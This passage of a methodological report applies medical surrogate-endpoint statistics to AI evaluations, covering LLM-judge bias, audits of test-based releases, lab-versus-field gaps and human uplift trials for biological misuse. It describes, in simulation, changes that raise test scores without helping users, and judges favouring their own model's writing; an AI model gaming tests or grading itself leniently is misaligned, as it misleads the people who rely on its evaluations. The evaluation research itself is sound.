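where HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events with the new treatment divided by the rate with the old one. A treatment that lowers the rate of progression or death by 20% should therefore lower the death rate by about 17%. Some of this agreement is built in, because a death counts as an event in both measures.

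### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² of 0.6 is harder to interpret than one of 0.98, which is clearly good, or 0.02, which is clearly bad. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the final outcome.

To find the threshold, researchers start with the fitted line and add a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true effect of a new treatment with some stated confidence. For small effects on the surrogate, the interval usually includes zero, so the treatment might do nothing for patients. The threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the interval excludes zero. Many drugs might reach a threshold of a 10% reduction in tumour growth, but if the threshold is a 95% reduction, the surrogate is almost useless, even with a high R².

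### Applying the method to language models

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies these ideas to changes in products built on language models. Each change, such as a new prompt or a different model, takes the place of a trial. An offline test, which the company runs before release, measures the effect on the surrogate. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version, measures the effect on the final outcome. This outcome is something the company wants to improve, such as the share of support requests it resolves, and is not necessarily a harm.

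A/B tests also capture any change in users' requests that a new model causes. Because of such changes, a ranking based on a fixed set of prompts is guaranteed to match the live ranking only under certain conditions, according to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026). If a company has no good reason to think those conditions hold, it needs a live experiment.

Schultzberg distinguishes four kinds of validity that people might have in mind when they call a test valid.

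| Kind of validity | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Does an automated judge label individual outputs as people would? | Agreement between the judge and human labels |
| Cross-system | Does the test rank different models as people would? | Benchmark scores and human preferences |
| Unit-level | Within one trial, does the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate? | Both measures for the same users |
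| Trial-level | Across many changes, do effects on the test predict effects in use? | Pairs of effects from past changes |

Developers usually check output-level and cross-system validity, but a company deciding whether to release a change without an A/B test needs trial-level validity. Unit-level validity is Prentice's fourth criterion. Developers normally can't check it for an offline test, because the users who experience the outcome never saw the model outputs that the test scores.

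A surrogate can have perfect unit-level validity and no trial-level validity. Schultzberg proves this with an example that amounts to four equally common changes to a product. Each change affects the outcome only through the surrogate, but the strength and direction of the link differ from one change to the next.

| Change | Effect on surrogate | Effect on outcome per unit of surrogate | Effect on outcome |
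|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

A gain of either 1 or 2 on the surrogate is equally likely to help or harm users. The surrogate is therefore useless for deciding which changes to release, even though a researcher who studied any one change closely would find that the surrogate fully explained that change's effect.

A surrogate can also fail Prentice's fourth criterion in every trial and still predict the average effect of every change perfectly. This would happen if each change raised the surrogate and the outcome by exactly the same amount on average, but a user's score on one was unrelated to their score on the other.

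### How large a gain is enough

Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent. The test measures how often its replies resolve a request correctly under company policy. The outcome is how often customers' problems are resolved with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. In the example's invented figures, true effects on the test have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (a variance of 4) across the company's changes, true effects on the outcome have a standard deviation of 0.3 points (a variance of 0.09), and the true R² between them is 0.6.

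The company can't see the true effects, only estimates of them. The standard error is 1 point for the test, which adds 1 to the variance, and 0.3 points for the A/B test, which adds 0.09. The share of the observed variance that is real is therefore 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, for the test and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5, for the A/B test. The R² that the company would observe is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

so a fairly strong relationship looks weak. The company can correct for this by subtracting the known error variances before calculating R². The correction assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to errors in the A/B test, which is plausible if they use separate data. If the company scored the same conversations for both, the errors could be correlated. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 raised the average estimate of R² to 0.98, when the truth was still 0.6.

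Suppose the company will release a change without an A/B test only if there is at most a 10% chance that the change fails to improve the outcome. The average change gains 0.5 points on the test and 0.05 points in use, and each further point on the test adds only about 0.09 points to the predicted gain in use. A gain of 2.94 points on the test therefore predicts a gain of 0.28 points in use, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, which leaves a 10% chance that the real effect is zero or negative. The surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest test gain that meets the company's rule, is therefore 2.94 points.

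Under this rule, the company would release 14% of its changes immediately, abandon the 6% that lose 3.02 points or more on the test, and run A/B tests on the remaining 80%. The threshold depends on how well the test predicts the outcome and how precisely the company measures the test score. It falls to 1.85 points if the true R² is 0.9 and rises to 4.84 if the R² is 0.3. If the R² stays at 0.6 but the test's standard error doubles to 2 points, the threshold rises to 5.18.

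These thresholds assume that effects follow a normal distribution and that the company knows the true relationship, which in practice it has to estimate from past changes. In simulations with a 5% limit on releasing changes that don't help, a rule based on estimates from 100 past changes broke the limit 20% of the time. With 400 past changes, this fell to 6%.

The rule did worse when one change in five came from a hidden group whose test gains barely predicted gains in use. The estimated R² was still accurate on average, but 26% of the changes released under the rule failed to help, above the 10% limit. An accurate R² across all past changes therefore doesn't guarantee that the rule is safe for the changes with the highest scores.

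### When the grader treats two systems differently

When a language model acts as the judge, its mistakes matter less if it makes them equally often for both systems. In Schultzberg's example, the judge accepts 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both the old and the new system, every measured effect is 0.85 (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) times the real one. A real gain of 2.0 points is measured as 1.7, and the R² doesn't change.

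Now suppose that the judge accepts only 87% of the new system's good replies, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The old system's replies are good 63% of the time and the new system's 65%. The judge's pass rates are

old system: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new system: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The company measures a loss of 0.25 points when the real effect is a gain of 2.0 points. Adding more test items would only make it more confident in the wrong answer. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between the systems, it could conclude that the true effect was somewhere between a loss of 3.8 points and a gain of 3.2.

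A safety test can show a false reduction in failures if the judge wrongly flags harmless replies at different rates for the two models, just as it can if the judge catches harmful replies at different rates. Even small differences in false alarms matter when failures are rare. Suppose two models each give harmful replies 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the old model's harmless replies but only 1% of the new model's, the measured failure rates will be 2.88% and 1.89%, an apparent reduction of 34%.

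Language models are known to favour their own writing, so a model used as a judge may well treat two systems differently when one is built on that same model. Evaluators can correct for this by having people label a sample of outputs from both systems and estimating the judge's accuracy on each system separately. Averaging the judge's agreement with human labels over both systems would hide the problem.

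### Results from real products

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report encouraging results from Nubank, a digital bank. They tested ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, comparing each with the same basic version. For each, they plotted the change in average failure rate on the test against the change in how likely customers said they were to recommend the service when surveyed right after the conversation.

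The two versions that improved most on the test, cutting failures by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also improved most with customers, by up to 37 points. Another version barely improved on the test or with customers. Gupta and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but give no R².

The ten versions are not independent trials, because later versions kept many features of earlier ones. The company also used the test to rule out unpromising versions before they reached customers, so the plot omits versions that did badly on the test but might still have pleased customers. Such screening can make a relationship look stronger as well as weaker. In one of Schultzberg's examples, it produced a corrected R² of 1 when the true value was 0.6.

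The rise in customer score per point of test improvement also varied widely between Nubank's products. For an agent that helps people with overdue loans, test failures fell by 3.5 points and the customer score rose by 40. For an agent that handles credit limits, two of the failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, but the customer score rose by only 4.5. At the loan agent's ratio, it would have risen by more than 100. Each agent had its own tests, so a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other.

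Schultzberg's own data come from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments in which it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, the analysis covers 183 headline changes. A language model rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what the article offered, without withholding the point to make them click. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

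The ratings did not predict the clicks (corrected R² = 0.023). Measurement noise can't explain such a low figure, because both effects were measured fairly precisely (93% of the observed variance in the ratings and 74% of that in the clicks was real). The surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest gain in ratings that would predict a gain in clicks, was 134 points. The largest possible gain is 100, so every headline change would have needed an A/B test.

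This example illustrates the method and doesn't establish whether safety tests predict real-world risk. The judge rated how informative a headline was, but the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. A test that measured something closer to the outcome might have predicted it much better. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used the same archive to study language models as stand-ins for human participants. The models' raw outputs recovered 39% of the effect on people, and calibrating them against human data closed the gap. A test that understates an effect can still be useful if researchers have enough paired data to correct it.

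### Which changes belong together

A company could get more data by combining all its past changes, but this can create a correlation that doesn't exist among changes of any one kind. Suppose it makes two kinds of change equally often. One kind lowers both the test score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and the other raises both by 3 points on average. Within each kind, the two effects vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so R² is zero. In the combined data, each variance is 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so R² is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81.

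Something similar could happen with safety tests. Major upgrades might improve both a model's score and its behaviour in use, while small adjustments to a prompt or filter affect the two independently. The combined data would then make the test look reliable, but the test would not help in choosing between small adjustments. For the same reason, a strong correlation across models of very different ability is poor evidence that a test can predict the effect of a minor update. In a simulation of two kinds of change with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02, the combined R² was 0.27. A release rule based on the combined data, with a 5% error limit, was wrong about 10.6% of the changes it released from the group with the lower R².

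Schultzberg therefore advises companies to define the kinds of change in advance and never to combine them. Medical statisticians put more emphasis on variety. Buyse and colleagues argue that a surrogate is more credible if its relationship to the outcome it stands for stays constant across different patients and treatments, and Burzykowski recommends validating surrogates on several classes of drug. Even then, Burzykowski calls applying the result to a new class of drug a "leap of faith".

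These positions are compatible if researchers first fit a separate line for each kind of change. If the lines are similar, there is some reason to hope the test will also work for a new kind of change. If they differ, the combined R² may not describe any of them.

### Why relying on a test hides later failures

A test that once predicted outcomes can stop doing so, and a company that relies on it may not notice. Once the company releases high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it no longer measures their effects in use. It still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but those results could look normal while the high-scoring changes do harm. Schultzberg proves that, without further evidence, the company's data would be consistent with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the changes released without A/B tests.

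In one of the simulations, a company considers 150 changes in each period and releases about 19 of them on test results alone, with a 10% limit on changes that fail to help. After six periods, developers start to find changes that raise the test score without helping users, so beyond a gain of 2 points, a higher score predicts a worse outcome. The share of released changes that fail to help then rises from about 6% to 31%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

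The solution is to audit a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip the A/B test. The sample has to be random because the changes the company already doubted would not represent the rest. In the simulation, auditing 40% of the changes that skipped the test detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods. Returning to A/B tests for every change once the audits detected the problem cut unhelpful releases after the break from 59 to 23 per run. Audits need not delay a release, since the company can keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

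An AI developer would do this kind of audit by randomly selecting some safety updates that did well on tests and measuring their effects on real conversations. The audit matters most when developers train or select models using the same test whose results they later report.

### What paired data on safety would contain

A comparable data set for safety would have one row for each intervention, such as a new filter, a round of safety training or a change of model. Each row would give the intervention's effect on a test score, its effect on the failure rate in use, as measured in a randomised comparison, and the standard error of each effect. The data set would include interventions that did badly on the test, and human labels to check the grader's accuracy with and without each intervention.

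In medicine, *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* gives ten trials as the minimum for judging whether treatment effects on a surrogate measure predict effects on the outcome it stands in for. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that a company would need a few hundred interventions of the same kind before it could safely release changes based on test results alone.

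Those rows would cover only the link from test scores to behaviour. To cover the link from behaviour to harm, each row would also need to include the intervention's effect on injuries, deaths or losses. Detecting that effect for a harm that occurs twice per million conversations would take about 24 million conversations with each version for every row, based on the previous section's calculation.

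For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found no clear view of how to deal with threats to external validity, the extent to which results hold outside the test. Five interviews can't represent the field, but they led to a recommendation to integrate benchmarks with real deployments, which would be necessary to build a data set pairing test scores with outcomes in use.

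OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) comes close to pairing gains on a test with gains in use. It compares an updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version in three areas. For each area, it gives the share of test replies that fell short of the company's standards and an estimate of how much such replies decreased in real traffic.

| Area | Failure rate on the test | Relative reduction on the test | Estimated relative reduction in real traffic |
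|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test correctly predicted that failures would fall in all three areas, and the reductions in real traffic were large. But it overstated the improvement in two areas. For psychosis and mania, the test result implied that 11% of the original failures would remain, while the estimate for real traffic implies 35%, about three times as many. Some difference is unsurprising, because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies.

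These pairs are much weaker evidence than three drug trials would be. They come mainly from a single update, so we can't tell from them whether a larger gain on the test would predict a larger gain in use for the next update. OpenAI does not describe a randomised comparison, and its figure for self-harm in real traffic also reflects other safeguards it introduced around the same time. It also warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small differences in method could change the estimates substantially. Every pair measures whether replies met the company's standards, not what happened to the people who read them.

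*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) also compares OpenAI's test results with real traffic and covers more categories of failure, but its main aim is to predict how often a model will fail rather than how much an intervention will help.

Even OpenAI's three pairs don't share a single conversion rate between test and real traffic. For psychosis and mania, the reduction in real traffic was 73% as large as the reduction on the test. For emotional reliance it was 85% as large, and for self-harm it was slightly larger than the test reduction. Absolute reductions are even less consistent, since a fall of 65 percentage points on one test and a fall of 14 points on another both corresponded to an estimated 65% reduction in real traffic.

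## Effects measured in the laboratory and again in the field

OpenAI's three pairs of results are too few to establish how much of a test gain usually remains in real use. Economists, psychologists and education researchers have compared many more effects in research studies and in ordinary conditions. In some fields most of the average effect disappeared outside the studies, while in others the two sets of results agreed closely.

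### Nudges in research and in government

A nudge is a small change to how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. It forbids nothing and barely affects anyone's finances. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 74 nudges from 26 trials in academic journals with 241 nudges from 126 trials by two "nudge units", which apply behavioural science to US government services. The government trials covered more than 23 million people and included every eligible trial the units had run since 2015, whether or not the nudge worked.

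Each trial measured take-up, such as the share of people who got a vaccine or joined a savings plan. The average effect was much smaller in the government trials, but the size of the difference depends on the effect measure.

| Average effect on take-up | Academic journals | Government units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute increase | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points | 84% smaller |
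| Relative increase | 33.4% | 8.0% | 76% smaller |
| Log odds ratio | 0.50 | 0.27 | 46% smaller |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap in percentage points to selective publication. The best result was less than one standard error above the usual threshold for statistical significance in nine of the academic trials, and less than one standard error below it in only two. They estimate that trials with no significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as trials with at least one. Without this selection, the average academic effect would have been 3.9 percentage points.

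Small samples make the problem worse. The median academic nudge went to 484 people, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. A result in a trial that size has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant, so a true effect of 1.4 points could reach significance only if chance made it look about three times as large. The median government nudge went to 10,006 people, which lowered the threshold to about 0.6 points. In simulations, small samples alone left the average effect of the government nudges at 1.4 points, but small samples and selective publication together raised it to 3.35 points.

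The 70% figure is uncertain. One version of the model gives 66%, with a standard error of 26 percentage points, and another gives 77%. In a 2020 working paper, the same researchers concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap. Most of the gap that publication bias doesn't explain seems to come from differences between the nudges. For example, 28% of the academic nudges involved in-person contact, compared with less than 1% of the government ones.

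These results don't show how a single nudge's effect changes between the laboratory and the field, because the government units did not repeat the academic nudges and DellaVigna and Linos excluded laboratory experiments from both samples. Published effects can therefore be several times too large even when researchers measure people's real choices. A developer's reported effects can be inflated in the same way if it reports only its most successful safeguards.

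People who rely on published results may also expect too much. DellaVigna and Linos asked 66 academic researchers and 28 nudge practitioners to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median academic predicted 4.0 points and the median practitioner 1.95.

### Laboratory and field results in psychology

Psychologists have compared laboratory and field results more directly. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, found that the two largely agreed across topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses. Each pair gives the average effect in the laboratory and in the field, or at least in more realistic conditions. Mitchell expressed both as correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1.

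The average effect was about 0.17 in both the laboratory and the field. But the difference between the two effects in a pair had a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. In 30 of 215 pairs (14%), the two effects were in opposite directions.

| Subfield | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field effects | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
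| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| All subfields | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |

These correlations exclude one extreme pair from social psychology. Including it would lower the overall correlation to 0.64. Squaring the correlations gives R² values that can be compared with the trial-level R² in medicine: about 0.79 for workplace psychology, 0.28 for social psychology and 0.50 overall. The statisticians who studied the eye disease trials judged an R² of 0.69 too low.

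Even a subfield's correlation can be a poor guide to a particular topic. Laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.63 in leadership studies by workplace psychologists and at 0.93 in those by social psychologists, although these figures come from only ten and seven pairs, respectively.

Selective publication may explain the apparent conflict between the lack of an average loss and the results on nudges. Meta-analyses rely heavily on published studies, and if selective publication inflates laboratory and field effects equally, comparing them won't reveal it. DellaVigna and Linos could detect the inflation because they had a complete record of the government trials.

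For a company choosing one safeguard, the variation matters more than the average, because a test could be accurate on average across many safeguards and still be badly wrong about the one it chooses.

### Standardised effect sizes

Many tests in psychology and education use arbitrary scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size. The most common is Cohen's d:

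d = (mean of treatment group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. Because d divides the improvement by this number, the same improvement produces a larger d in a group of similar people than in a more varied one.

Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, describes a trial of maths tutoring for boys in struggling Chicago high schools. Tutoring raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations when the researchers used the spread of scores in the comparison group, but by 0.19 when they used the national spread. If the national standard deviation were 100 points, the gain would be 19 points in both cases, and the standard deviation in the comparison group would be about 83. The effect fell to 0.13 when the researchers averaged it over every student offered tutoring, because many did not take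 it up.

A narrow safety test can inflate an effect in the same way. Suppose new training lowers the average harmfulness of a model's replies by 4 points on a 100-point scale. If the test prompts all come from a few templates, the standard deviation of the scores might be only 5 points, which gives a d of 0.8. If the standard deviation across real requests is 20 points, the same 4-point improvement gives a d of 0.2.

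In the 1960s, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A developer could therefore describe the same improvement as either large or small. Cohen based the labels on a few small laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates, and recommended them only when researchers had nothing better.

Kraft proposes new thresholds for education, based on 1,942 effects on standardised test scores from 747 randomised trials. An effect below 0.05 is small, and one of 0.20 or more is large. The median effect was 0.10, so most of these effects fall below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. Kraft also recommends considering what each programme costs and how easily schools could expand it.

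| Programme | Effect on maths scores | Cost per student | Ease of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tutoring | 0.23 | More than $2,500 a year | Reasonable, but needs many good tutors |
| Bonuses that teachers repay if students don't improve | 0.22 | $40 to $200 | Hard, because unions would probably object |
| Free school breakfasts | 0.09 | $50 to $200 a year | Easy |
| Investment in school buildings | 0.08 | About $5,000 over six years | Fairly easy, though expensive |

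Free breakfasts had less than half the effect of tutoring but cost at most 8% as much. Similarly, a filter that blocks 30% of harmful replies and rarely interrupts legitimate work might prevent more harm than one that blocks 60% but interrupts so much work that most companies switch it off.

### Accuracy on old and new data

Machine learning researchers have long studied how well results on one data set predict results on another, mostly with image classifiers, which are much simpler than today's language models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on two sets of new examples, one from the same source as its training data and one from a different source.

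Models were usually less accurate on data from a different source, but the size of the drop was predictable. When the researchers plotted accuracy on one source against accuracy on the other, the models fell almost exactly on a line. The R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, and 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet and a later reproduction of it.

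Even a perfect line of this kind doesn't preserve percentage reductions in error. Miller and colleagues found these lines after applying a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy to the corresponding point on a normal distribution. Suppose the line lowers every transformed accuracy by 0.5. A model with 90% accuracy on the old data will have 78.3% on the new data, and one with 95% will have 87.4%. The second model's error rate is 50% lower than the first's on the old data (5% versus 10%), but 42% lower on the new data (12.6% versus 21.7%).

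For some data sets, the results did not fall along a line. In one task, models looked for breast cancer in tissue images. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2025 that the line depends on which data sets researchers choose. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates their argument with a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would do well on similar X-rays but miss patients who had not yet been treated.

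Salaudeen and Koyejo found that many popular data sets for testing performance on new data do produce a line. They argue that these data sets are wrong for testing whether a model relies on misleading shortcuts, because a model that uses every pattern in the training data also does well on the new data. The line is therefore good evidence about changes in the data that leave those patterns intact, but not about changes that break them.

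*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when data contain errors and irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on the old data can be less accurate on the new data.

Shortcuts also affect safety filters. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts and found that the features identifying a prompt's data set overlapped with those marking it as malicious. A classifier might therefore partly learn to recognise the data set instead of malicious content. Seven standard fixes changed performance on new data by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, too little to close a gap of 8.4 points.

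Shortcuts are harder to correct when there are few examples of rare cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for removing shortcuts from models. For most data sets, the researchers had only two examples of each rare group for choosing settings. Results on these examples overstated how well the corrected models would do on new data, and sometimes made the wrong settings look best. A developer that tunes a safeguard on a few examples of a rare harm runs the same risk.

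### Which effects carried over

Large laboratory effects were much less likely than small ones to reverse in the field. In Mitchell's data, 22.7% of small laboratory effects (0.20 or less) changed direction, compared with 6.1% of medium effects and 2.6% of large ones (above 0.40). Some of the reversals are probably due to chance, because a small error can change the sign of an effect near zero. Large effects still tended to shrink. Mitchell's fitted line predicts a field effect of 0.38 from a laboratory effect of 0.50. This is a reason to trust the direction of a large improvement on a safety test more than its exact size.

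The realism of the experiment may also matter. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests that workplace psychologists get more reliable results because they "try to bring the field into the lab". Social psychologists more often try to produce the same thoughts and feelings with artificial materials. Social psychologists also study more small effects, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because among small effects alone the correlation between laboratory and field was still 0.53 in workplace psychology and 0.30 in social psychology, although both figures are imprecise.

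In education, effects were larger on outcomes close to the intervention. Kraft cites a review in which coaching improved teachers' classroom practice by 0.47 standard deviations but their students' test scores by only 0.18. Effects were often two to four times as large on tests that researchers designed to match what they had taught as on broad state tests.

Programmes that required many people to change their behaviour were harder to expand. The US Department of Education funded 67 programmes because of earlier evidence that they worked, but only 12 produced significant benefits at a larger scale. Some of the others may have had benefits too small for their evaluations to detect. Kraft expects fewer problems with changes such as installing air conditioning, which require little from teachers. By the same reasoning, a filter that runs automatically on every reply is more likely to keep its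 effect than a warning that works only if users check the model's advice.

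## Experiments with people who use AI systems

The effect of a chatbot's advice depends on the person using it, who may describe the problem badly, misread the answer or ignore it. To measure the combined effect of the person and the system, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI. Large experiments in medicine, biology and political persuasion have all found smaller effects than earlier tests suggested. Those tests overstated how much models help in medicine and how dangerous they are in the other two areas.

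### Medical advice

In a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition, such as meningitis, and decide how to respond, from self-care to going to hospital. The researchers also tested the models alone, giving them a complete description in a single prompt. This account of the trial comes from Raman and colleagues, who reanalysed it.

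| Who answered | Correct condition | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | 34% | 44% |

People who used a model did no better than a control group who had none.

The test was more misleading on the task where the models did better. When identifying conditions, the models alone had an error rate of 5%, while people using them had an error rate of 66%, 13 times as high. For choosing next steps, the rates were 44% and 56%, so the error rate was only about a quarter higher for people using the models, and no single correction for human involvement would have worked for both tasks.

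Improving such a model's test score might barely help its users. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on conditions, from 5% to 2.5%, and users' accuracy remains 36% of the model's (34/95). Users' accuracy would rise from 34% to 34.9%, and their error rate would fall by about 1%.

Raman and colleagues estimated where the accuracy was lost by relaxing the test's assumptions one at a time.

| Setting | Correct condition |
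|---|---|
| Description written by doctors, single prompt | 95% |
| Description written by users, single prompt | 83% |
| Conversation with users | 64% |
| Users' own final decisions | 34% |

A developer could measure the first two drops, 31 points in all, by testing the model on conversations and messages from ordinary people. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the model's answers, which no test of the model alone can measure. Raman and colleagues suggest studying how often people follow the advice. If people nearly always follow it, the quality of the advice is a reasonable substitute for the quality of their decisions. Otherwise, the developer needs an experiment with people, or a change to the product that makes the advice harder to overlook.

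The half-and-half split between the first two drops may not apply elsewhere, because it depends on the order in which the researchers relaxed the assumptions and the estimates come from one trial. Accuracy can also fall when no user is involved. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, in which models that did well on medical licensing exams did up to 15% worse on records of real hospital patients.

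### What an uplift trial measures

Researchers who study misuse use similar experiments to ask how much a model helps someone do harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is

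U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it.

The ratio, like any relative measure, leaves out how common success was to begin with. It is also infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial an infinite ratio could easily be due to chance. If 5% of people could do a task unaided, a comparison group of 20 would have no successes 36% of the time.

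The uplift ratio also limits how much a safeguard can achieve, because people who can't get help from a model can still use other tools. A safeguard that blocked all of the model's help would reduce the success rate from HAI to H, a relative reduction of 1 − 1/U. One that blocked half the gain would achieve half that reduction.

| Uplift ratio | Reduction in successes if the safeguard blocks half of the gain | Reduction if it blocks all of it |
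|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 15% | 30% |
| 2.62 | 31% | 62% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |

A developer might cut harmful replies on a test by 100% and still prevent only 30% of successful misuse. For a catastrophic harm, that reduction could still be well worth having. The calculation assumes the same number of people would attempt misuse with or without a model's help. If some would give up without it, the safeguard would prevent more.

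Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills, which adds another surrogate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on a safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient result, which is low by the standards of medicine.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

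By 2025, written tests had become much less useful for ruling out biological misuse. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

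*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Active Site that tested whether such scores translated into practical ability. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represented parts of a process for making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

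The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

Success was much rarer than expected. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

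Other results also suggested a modest benefit. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and compared how many people in each group reached each step. The share was larger in the AI group for 21 of the steps. These results make it unlikely that the models were useless, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a novice could complete the whole process. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so the success rates are weak evidence of what someone starting from nothing could do.

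*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) used models from the same period but tested people on written and computer-based problems. Its 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, worked either only with AI or only without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

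The written tests suggested much more uplift than the laboratory trial found. Dividing 4.16 by 1.42 would not give a reliable conversion factor, because the studies had different participants and measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues also describe a roughly fourfold increase on one test as the most extreme case, so the 4.16 may be an odds ratio, which would overstate the gain in accuracy. Even so, a developer who used the written result to estimate practical uplift from these models would probably have overstated it.

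In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, as in the medical trial. The same may have happened in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. They point out that test questions usually come from experts who know the right terminology, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

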